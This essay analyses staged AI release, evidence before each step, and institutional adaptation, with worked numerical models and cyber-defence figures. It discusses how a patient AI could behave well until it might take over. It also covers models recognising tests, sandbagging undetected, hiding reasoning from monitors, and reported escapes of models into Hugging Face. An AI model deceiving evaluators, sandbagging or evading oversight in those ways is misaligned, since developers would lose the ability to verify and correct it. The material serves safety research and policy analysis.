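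Developers can still learn before a critical try. They can run experiments, and they might catch a system attempting to take over and learn from the attempt. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in conditions that were similar enough and much less dangerous. A core part of Carlsmith's worry is that this kind of practice may not be possible with AI, because lower-stakes situations may not teach people enough about a system's motives, for example if the system is actively working against their attempts to find out.

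According to Carlsmith, the critical point comes when AI systems first have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the systems' limits and must depend on their choices. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | Prospects for preventing the advantage, according to Carlsmith |
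|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single system |
| Coordination | A group of agents agree to act together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping agents from communicating does not prevent it |
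| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each one |

Time matters most in the last row. If one agent escapes six months before another, people may have recovered full control before the second acts, but a few days might not be enough. Longer spacing between releases could plausibly help, because people would meet fewer new systems at once and could deal with one system's failures before the next arrived.

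Small steps help much less against a unilateral advantage. Some step, however small, will be the first to produce a system that could take over, and Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when they have taken that step. He adds that success is a matter of probability, so there may be a succession of systems, each somewhat more likely to succeed if it tried. An impatient system might try too early, fail and reveal the problem, but a patient one would behave well until its chances were good. Small steps would then give the developer a longer record of good behavior to mistake for evidence of safety.

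To find this failure before it does damage, a developer could test a model in a sealed environment, offering it apparent chances to gain money, access or freedom from oversight, and check whether it misbehaves more often as the prize grows. A clear rise would be strong evidence that developers cannot trust a record from low-stakes use at high stakes. If the model never takes the prize, that is reassuring only to the extent that the model believed the prize was real.

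### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers have measured it in two main ways: asking a model to sort real conversations from tests, and searching its written reasoning for suggestions that the conversation may be a test. Both produce percentages that can be used to calculate how misleading a test result might be.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p in real use, recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those tests. Testers will then observe a rate of (1 − r)p, so the true rate is 1/(1 − r) times the observed rate. The table applies this to results from OpenAI's models, including those from Apollo Research's evaluation of Astra.

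| Model and material | How researchers measured recognition | Share recognised | Largest multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, replayed ChatGPT conversations | Asked the model to sort tests from real use | 5.1% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed coding tasks | Looked for awareness in its reasoning | 2.8% | 1.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same coding tasks | Looked for awareness in its reasoning | 9.6% | 1.11 |
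| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests at one setting | Looked for mentions of a test | 41.1% | 1.70 |

These multiples are small. Even in Apollo's tests, perfect behaviour in every sample where Astra mentioned a test would hide less than half of the misbehaviour. But the multiple rises to 20 if a model recognises 95% of tests, and to 100 if it recognises 99%. GPT-5.2 nearly always recognised the traditional evaluations that Williams and colleagues used, so the true rate of misbehaviour there could be many times the observed one. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and noticing a test may not change its behaviour.

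The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a model is no more likely to recognise a revealing test as a test than a dull one. A scenario with an exposed password and a chance to steal may look much more staged than a request to fix a spreadsheet. A model could therefore recognise few tests overall but most of the revealing ones.

Models may also suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately on an evaluation, it could do so undetected. Such underperformance would make new abilities harder to find, since a developer might wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to carry out an attack. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade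 its monitors, so they don't establish whether it does so on its own.

Researchers can test for the effect more directly by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing its behaviour. A difference would show that results from recognisable tests don't apply to real use. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI also recommended hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training. Otherwise, training may reward reasoning that merely looks innocent. A threshold for test awareness poses a similar risk if a developer can meet it by training a model to stop mentioning tests.

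Releasing models in smaller steps does little to stop them from recognising tests and behaving better during them, because a test is no harder to recognise when the next model is similar to the last. Real use involves genuine requests, so it can reveal faults that a model shows whenever it thinks nobody is checking. This is one of the better arguments for learning from release. But a model that is waiting for higher stakes before misbehaving would behave well with real customers too.

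### The argument from continuous progress

The case for applying lessons from earlier systems to later ones depends largely on the idea that AI improves continuously. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive all at once. On that view, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The way to make the next system safe is then to learn from the current one, which makes release part of safety work.

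This argument has considerable merit. If progress is incremental, developers will make many attempts to align general-purpose systems, and can learn from each one, before any system is stronger than the rest of humanity. The argument also explains why people disagreed so sharply about ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, those who expected a sudden leap thought the release was harmful to AGI safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as an opportunity to learn.

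The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series that gives individual authors' views. The response objects first to the word "continuous", which in AI forecasting usually means that progress follows the trend people would have extrapolated from past data. Such a trend can be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Predicting such a change in advance does not make it manageable.

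A stronger objection is that alignment methods may stop working as AI becomes more capable. Around 2023, OpenAI said that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Those techniques depended on human supervision, and people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If that is right, a technique could work on every system whose answers people can check, then fail on the first system whose answers they can't. This could happen even if capability rose smoothly, and it would happen when developers most needed the technique to work.

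MIRI also argues that uncertainty does not oblige anyone to proceed. Developers could test whether a more intelligent species gains power over a less intelligent one by building a superintelligence and competing with it. If they think this experiment is likely to kill everyone, they should not run it. They should reason from the evidence they have, including the many species of large animals that died out around the time humans arrived. OpenAI hopes to use advanced AI to help solve the alignment problem, but MIRI replies that nobody knows whether a system could solve it before it could cause a catastrophe. A company that believes its product might cause extinction should therefore have to show that it will not.

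MIRI reads too much into OpenAI's statement when it takes it to imply that the only meaningful evidence comes from building ever more advanced models. OpenAI writes of learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory, and it says that it may test dangerous models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. The objections about speed and supervision are much harder to answer. They show that continuous progress doesn't guarantee that lessons will keep carrying over from one model to the next, and OpenAI concedes this in its own caveat. But they don't show that lessons fail to carry over between two similar models today.

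### Evidence before each step

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* stresses that the public had never had access to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A serious failure can therefore happen before there is any release to learn from, so some of the evidence has to be gathered before release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its High capability level, which means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, which means it could open up new routes to such harm, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

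In August 2026 OpenAI went further and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that it was first using smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

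OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, turned this practice into a general proposal. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, the industry's term for its most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. New abilities therefore also make the safety case itself harder to write. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal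 or external deployment.

Two months later, OpenAI described its whole process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model advances. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. During internal deployment it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and during external deployment it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. IT之家 reports that OpenAI acknowledges safety cases slow its releases but says they give it more confidence in going ahead.

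OpenAI also brought in outsiders to check some of the evidence. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo's part, which TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes in most detail, is to check four claims.

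1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Together these claims resemble part of a safety case, and they make its weak points easy to find. A model that recognises tests could satisfy the second claim by behaving well only when tested. The third draws on internal use, where stakes and settings may differ from those the model meets later. Astra's better control over its written reasoning makes the fourth less certain. Still, the claims partly support one another, because a model that hides its intentions in tests might reveal them in its training records or during months of ordinary work inside the company.

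The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators with the same access as employees. The blogger TheZvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of that promise.

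The change partly establishes the burden of proof that MIRI wanted, because the developer has to make an argument before it proceeds. The later proposal that InfoCom describes would extend this requirement to every developer whose models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

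Safety cases still require developers to infer from one system to another. When OpenAI studied smaller training runs before starting its largest one, it assumed the small runs would resemble the large one, much as a staged release assumes early users will resemble later ones. Carlsmith expects many of the most relevant near-term safety cases to rest heavily on the claim that a system could not do something dangerous even if it tried. Relying on that claim is a critical try, and the claim is harder to support if the model can underperform without being detected.

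How much evidence a developer can gather before release depends on the type of failure. For an AI system that might take over, evidence gathered after release may come too late, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on the safety case. For misuse and everyday faults, much of the evidence still comes from release, because outside users make requests that nobody at the company thought of, and the developer can replay their conversations with the next model. Before letting the new bank agent move money, its developer could show that the agent resists every known fraud and that each payment has a limit. The developer would still have to monitor the agent closely at the first bank for frauds that nobody had thought to test.

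## How can gradual release give institutions time to adjust?

While the developer watches the new bank agent for frauds that nobody predicted, people outside the company also need to prepare. The bank must decide who refunds a customer when the agent pays the wrong person. Police need a way to trace money that an AI system has sent, and the regulator needs inspectors who can read the agent's logs. This work reduces the damage that the agent's mistakes or a criminal's tricks can do, even though the agent itself stays the same.

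*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking as given which capabilities developers create and how far they spread. Gradual release changes how fast a capability spreads, so it is not itself adaptation under this definition. But it gives other people a chance to adapt, and the paper recommends that AI companies release models in stages for this reason.

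### The adaptation cycle

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as developing in five stages: a developer creates a capability, users get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage once harm has occurred.

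In one of their cases, terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure. For example, a small group that lacks the skill to write attack software might use an AI system to find a flaw in the programs that run a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and security agencies could get better at spotting intruders early. To defend the grid, its operator could use AI to find and patch the flaw first, and could trade warnings with other operators. If the power fails anyway, the remedies include backup power in hospitals, engineers who have rehearsed restarting the grid, and compensation for people's losses.

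Even for a single threat, the time needed to adapt varies widely between these responses. An operator may install a patch within days, but it needs a budget to buy backup generators, and a treaty can take many years.

Whatever the response, Bernardi and colleagues say that society has to keep repeating a cycle of three steps.

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
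2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work.

For the grid operator, the first step is to learn that AI can find flaws of this kind and work out which systems are exposed. The second might be to compare rewriting old software with disconnecting it from the internet. The third is to make the change, test it with a simulated attack, and start again with whatever risk remains.

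A release can greatly speed up the first step because it shows people what AI can do, but it does much less for the third. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why a society may fail to act on what it knows: too few people understand the response, institutions lack the money or skill to carry it out, or countries fail to coordinate. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

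### Notice, experience and time

A release can give institutions notice that a capability exists, experience of using it, and time to respond. A hospital, for example, might learn that AI can find flaws in its software. By using the AI, its staff can also learn how many of the reported flaws are false alarms and how long each report takes to check. This knowledge doesn't help much if a more capable model arrives before they have had time to fix anything.

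Institutions get time to adjust only when developers space out their releases. If a developer publishes a stronger model every month, the world gets plenty of notice and experience, but only a month to adjust to each new level of capability. If the developer instead finishes a model and holds it back for a year without telling anyone, institutions can't use that year well because they don't know what to prepare for. The developer can provide useful time before a release, by announcing the model and then waiting, or after it, by holding back the next one.

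### When releases outpace institutions

Suppose a new level of AI capability arrives every 4 months, starting today, and institutions need 12 months to handle each one. If institutions work on one level at a time, they will have handled two of the six levels that arrive in the first two years. Their backlog will keep growing by two levels a year.

The delay also grows with each level. Level k arrives in month 4(k − 1), and institutions finish adjusting to it in month 12k, so society lives with it for 12k − 4(k − 1) = 8k + 4 months before that adjustment is complete. That is 12 months for the first level and 52 months for the sixth.

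However, institutions can work on several levels at once. One agency can deal with this year's voice fraud while another prepares for next year's automated hacking. The table shows the effect of this overlap if each level still takes 12 months.

| Levels handled in parallel | Finished after 2 years (6 arrived) | Finished after 4 years (12 arrived) | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Grows by two levels a year |
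| 2 | 3 | 7 | Grows by one level a year |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | Stays the same |

Institutions must be able to work on three levels at once, which is the rate of arrival (1/4 per month) multiplied by the time each level takes (12 months). With that capacity, the backlog stops growing. But adapting to each level still takes a year after it arrives, so society always has two or three levels that it has not finished adapting to.

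To shorten that year, institutions must either work faster or start earlier. If they hear of each level 8 months before it arrives and begin at once, they finish 4 months after it arrives. They could also skip a level if preparing for a newer one would cover it. A single team that always turned to the newest level would stay between three and five levels behind. If a developer spaced levels 12 months apart, one team would keep up.

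The figures are illustrative, but a four-month gap is plausible. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under five months later. Both companies restricted access at first so that defenders could repair software before attackers had comparable tools.

### The head start for defenders

About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The head start seems to have been valuable for companies that own their code and employ people to repair it. Outsiders can't check how valuable it was, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco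 can patch their own software without telling anyone (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

More is known about open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search this code for flaws, and it publishes a running count. In May, Coopersmith (2026) shared Anthropic's first figures for reports and patches with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the number of findings that outside firms had reviewed by then. The November figures come from Anthropic's latest count (2026).

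| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

After seven months, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That share had doubled since May, but the number waiting had tripled. Over that period, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if no more arrived.

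The true burden is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, often because maintainers asked it to, and some of those will be false alarms. Other reports describe flaws that maintainers reasonably decide not to fix. Anthropic may also miss some fixes, since maintainers sometimes don't announce them.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than on 8 September, while the number of candidates rose by 11,813 in the same period. Cornelißen traces the difference to what each figure includes. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is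 the better measure of repair work, though even by that count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

A head start of five months would be ample time to fix a single flaw. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and researchers customarily wait about another 45 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch. The two-week average probably understates how long patching usually takes, because the easiest repairs tend to come first. But the main obstacle was that the same few people had too many flaws to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

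Institutions did respond in parallel. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five large initiatives that industry groups announced within about two months in 2026. The team behind OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, told the magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. But more coalitions do not quickly produce more people who understand a particular piece of code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, 11 of 23 critical open-source projects in one survey had only one or two maintainers. Work from separate initiatives may therefore end up waiting for the same few people.

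A patch protects only the people who install it, so whether the 629 patches came in time depends on how quickly users updated, as well as on what attackers found. VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but so few may have been exploited because defenders fixed the flaws first. A catalogue of published flaws also can't reveal attacks on flaws that are still secret.

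OpenAI gave defenders a different kind of head start in August 2026, when it offered them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions. In tests, that version answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. It limited the first phase to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

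That phase was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Businesses therefore had days to prepare for the general model, but could have much longer to prepare for its dangerous functions if the safeguards held.

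Fewer figures on repairs are available for OpenAI. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that a later security model found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and 81 new flaws in Firefox. OpenAI also used the model to prepare patches for Linux. These numbers do not show how many flaws had been repaired before Astra reached paying customers.

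### How long a head start lasts

A developer can delay only its own models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. If maintainers keep releasing about 23 patches a week, they will have fixed roughly 14% of the flaws reported by November when December 2026 begins, and 26% by June 2027.

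The first rival model arrived sooner, in September, when OpenAI released Astra three months after Anthropic's forecast and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's best model. The forecast could still hold, because it was about many companies and about models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had put safeguards on Astra, and National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to bypass them. But a defender who had planned on six months without a comparable model from another company would have had less time than expected.

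Rivals catch up partly because reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall, limit the head start more severely. Fernholz writes that security professionals complain of going without the best models while attackers can run open-weight ones with the guardrails removed. Anthropic's range of 6 to 12 months covers AI companies in general, and it gives no separate date for open-weight models. If the first company to match Mythos published its weights, an open-weight model of that capability would arrive on the same date. A leak could have the same effect. Someone put Meta's Llama model online one week after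 Meta made it available to researchers on request.

Attackers may not need to match the best model. Anthropic says many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Max Justicz, the technical head of a robotics start-up, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to look for serious flaws in code he had examined years before. In two hours it found one that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported the flaw and the maintainers issued a patch. He had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence, which suggests that a patient attacker could join too.

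People also appear to be finding the same flaws independently. The number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November, according to VulnCheck. Part of that jump may be due to the company updating its records in large batches. But Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had already complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If several researchers find a flaw independently, an attacker can probably find it too.

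Governments responded more slowly than the developers and the industry coalitions. In July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to speed up the reporting and patching of flaws. The White House said the programme would use "existing authorities and resources", so it needed no new law, but a large part of the head start had still passed before it began.

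Legislation takes longer still. The European Parliament approved its text of the EU's AI Act on 14 June 2023. A late addition to the draft had created a category for "foundation models", the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Several generations of these systems were already in use by then, since GPT-3 had come out in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The law still had to go through a final round of negotiation.

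### Do releases use up the time they promise?

Any AI release may shorten the time society has to adjust, even if the developer wants to extend it. The blogger Scott Alexander raises this objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an early 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about OpenAI's statement defending a gradual transition to AGI. He writes that the company's critics think even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because each advance attracts money and competitors, so dangerous AI arrives sooner and everyone has fewer years to prepare.

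Alexander illustrates this with Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Its forecast for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control such a system. He suspects the forecasters over-reacted, and OpenAI would not have caused all of the change anyway.

He also argues that OpenAI was not following its own reasoning. A company that really wanted society to adjust would release one AI system, wait until society had fully adapted to it and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He says nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

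The two complaints are about separate losses of time. In the timing example, burning timeline moves the whole series of levels closer to today, while failing to wait shortens the gap between one level and the next. The first complaint is mostly about research and investment, which can speed up even if a company releases nothing. Releases speed them up further by showing rivals what is possible and what customers will pay for. The second complaint is about the release schedule, and a developer could address it by waiting longer between releases.

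OpenAI said in 2023 that the safest path combined short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI arrives soon but AI then takes a long time to become far more powerful. The best argument for this starts from the claim that time is more useful late in the process than early. Once powerful systems exist, safety researchers can run experiments on something that resembles the dangerous case. Legislators, who usually respond to things they can see, have actual systems to respond to. Ordinary people learn what AI does well and badly by living with it.

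The argument then holds only if hurrying now would slow progress later. One reason it might is compute overhang. If laboratories stop building AI systems while computer chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, the first to start again can use all the spare computing power at once and make a sudden leap. Laboratories that use the power as it becomes available keep each step small.

Coordination is another reason to release AI gradually. Agreements to slow down should be easier to reach while a handful of companies lead the field, most in Western countries and many worried about the risks. Waiting ten years could bring in more companies, some less cautious. If one cautious company withholds a model, another may release something similar a little later, so the public skips a step and faces a bigger change.

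Alexander guessed at several of these arguments and doubted them all. He writes that companies that tried to build a lead soon lost it. Google, Facebook and Anthropic, for example, had models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The safety researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also relies on companies that race today behaving responsibly later, and on governments responding sensibly when something goes wrong.

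Suppose hurrying loses L months before powerful AI arrives but gains G months during the later, more dangerous period, and a late month is worth v times as much as an early one. The disagreement is then about whether v × G is greater than L, which would make hurrying worthwhile. If hurrying loses twelve months and gains six, a late month need only be worth more than two early ones, which is easy to believe. If it lost the twelve years by which the Metaculus forecast moved and gained one year, a late month would have to be worth more than twelve early ones. Nobody has measured L or G, and G could be zero if rivals keep racing.

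The argument that extra time is worth more late than early is more convincing for safety research than for institutions. Researchers can't experiment on a powerful system until it exists, so a late month may well be worth several early ones to them. But a hospital can start buying backup generators now, and a treaty that takes ten years can't be completed during a two-year takeoff. For slow institutions, early months may be worth at least as much as late ones.

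A company can't choose a slow takeoff on its own either, since the pace depends on the technology and on its competitors. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. That might secure some of those late months, but only if rivals kept to the limit.

### Notice without release

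If releases intensify a race, it would be better for institutions to get advance warning of new capabilities some other way. Bernardi and colleagues list several sources of information available before a model is released. Before development, companies can report how much computing power they use and register large training runs, which gives an idea of where new capabilities will appear. Before deployment, developers and outside testers can measure dangerous capabilities and publish the results.

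Such early notice has already led to action. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they forecast that AI tools for finding flaws would spread. But forecasts are seldom specific enough for anyone to know exactly what to do. A grid operator who expects AI to get better at hacking has a reason to hire more engineers, but still doesn't know which program to repair.

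Announcements come later and can be more specific. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards and tests it was adding. It gave a similar warning in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview in April, it called the model "unreleased" and said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Within months the industry coalitions were forming, though the public had no access to Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that notice can work without general release, at least for specialists already alert to the problem.

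People have to believe the notice, and companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, wondered whether the Mythos announcement was largely a marketing campaign, because it came with so little evidence. Tests by outsiders are harder to dismiss. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. A bank or a government can learn nearly as much about the danger from a published result like this as from a public release, without criminals getting access to the model.

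Defenders learned something by using Mythos that neither a forecast nor a test result would have taught them. The April announcement was about the model's skill at finding flaws, but by May Anthropic had concluded that the difficult part was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

Defenders also learned not to trust the model's severity ratings. Help Net Security reports that Mythos had rated eight of 27 catalogued flaws as critical, and that independent reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. In one case the maintainers scored a "critical" flaw at 2.3, which is low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password to exploit it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five findings reported to him as confirmed and found only one flaw, of low severity. His project now accepts reports of less serious flaws only in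 public.

All this experience required someone to use the model on real software, but it came from restricted access and reports to maintainers, without a general release. It did not reach people outside the programme, such as those at a small firm that runs old software and has no security staff. An announcement gives them little they can act on, and they may need to see an attack or try a tool before they change anything.

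| Source | Notice | Experience | Time it can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Early but vague | None | Potentially years, if people act on it |
| Announcement or published test | Specific, if people believe it | None | The wait before release |
| Restricted access | Specific for those chosen, general for others | For those chosen | The wait before wider release or a rival's release |
| Public release | Open to everyone | Open to everyone | The wait before the next level |

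An announcement helps most when the developer then waits long enough for people to act on it. OpenAI's August warning about Astra gave defenders a few weeks to prepare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and the release began two days later.

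## When do the two goals call for different release decisions?

A developer may need only a few weeks to find out whether a model leaks passwords, while a power company may need years to replace old software. A release plan that suits one can be wrong for the other. This difference affects how large each release step should be, as well as how long to wait between steps.

### A small pilot or even steps

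Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone immediately brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is harmful, so the expected value of immediate release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Withholding it has a value of 0, so it is the better choice.

The developer could instead start with a pilot for 5% of users. If the system is safe, the pilot delays most of the benefit, at a cost of 1. If the system is harmful, the pilot does 5% of the full damage, which is 10, and there is a 90% chance that someone detects the harm and the developer cancels the full release. Otherwise the developer goes ahead and causes a further loss of 200. The whole plan is worth

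0.9 × (10 − 1) − 0.1 × (10 + 0.1 × 200) = 8.1 − 3 = +5.1.

The pilot makes it worthwhile to release a system that the developer should otherwise have kept back, but starting with half of all users does not. If the system is harmful, this larger first stage does damage of 100. With the same loss from delay and the same chance of detection as in the pilot, the plan is worth −3.9. Serving half the users early would reduce the loss from delay, but even if that loss were zero, the plan would be worth −3.

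The value of the 5% pilot depends heavily on the chance of detecting harm. If that chance is d, the pilot is worth 20d − 12.9. With no detection it is worth −12.9, which is worse than immediate release because the full harm still occurs and the benefits come later. The pilot is better than immediate release once d passes about 10%, but it is better than withholding the system only if d is above 64.5%.

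Now suppose everyone knows the system is safe, but its arrival disrupts workplaces, schools and courts. A step that gives access to a further share s of users does 6s² units of damage through disruption, so a step twice as large does four times the damage. Each extra step still adds 1 unit of damage through delay.

| Plan for a safe system | Disruption | Delay | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 6 | 0 | 4 |
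| 5%, then 95% | 5.43 | 1 | 3.57 |
| 50%, then 50% | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Three equal steps | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Four equal steps | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

Releasing in two half-steps reduces disruption by 3 and adds a delay penalty of 1, so it helps people adapt, but it exposes far too many of them to a system that may be harmful. The 5% pilot is useful for gathering evidence but nearly useless for adaptation. It reduces disruption by only 0.57, less than the delay penalty, because 95% of users still get the system on the same day.

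A developer with both worries can combine the plans. Suppose again that the system has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that even a safe system causes disruption. Immediate release is worth −16.4, release in two equal steps is worth −6.6, and a 5% pilot followed by release to everyone else is worth about +0.2. A 5% pilot followed by two steps of 47.5% each is worth about +2.5 if the middle stage gives people another 90% chance of detecting the harm. If the middle stage does not catch a fault that the pilot missed, this plan is still worth +0.7.

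The case for even steps depends on the assumption that disruption grows with the square of the step size, as in 6s². If disruption rose in proportion to step size, splitting the release would not reduce the total. The square is reasonable where ordinary turnover can absorb a small change but not a big one. For example, a call centre can shed 5% of its staff in a year by not replacing people who leave, but it can't shed half its staff that way.

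### Does evidence come from waiting or from use?

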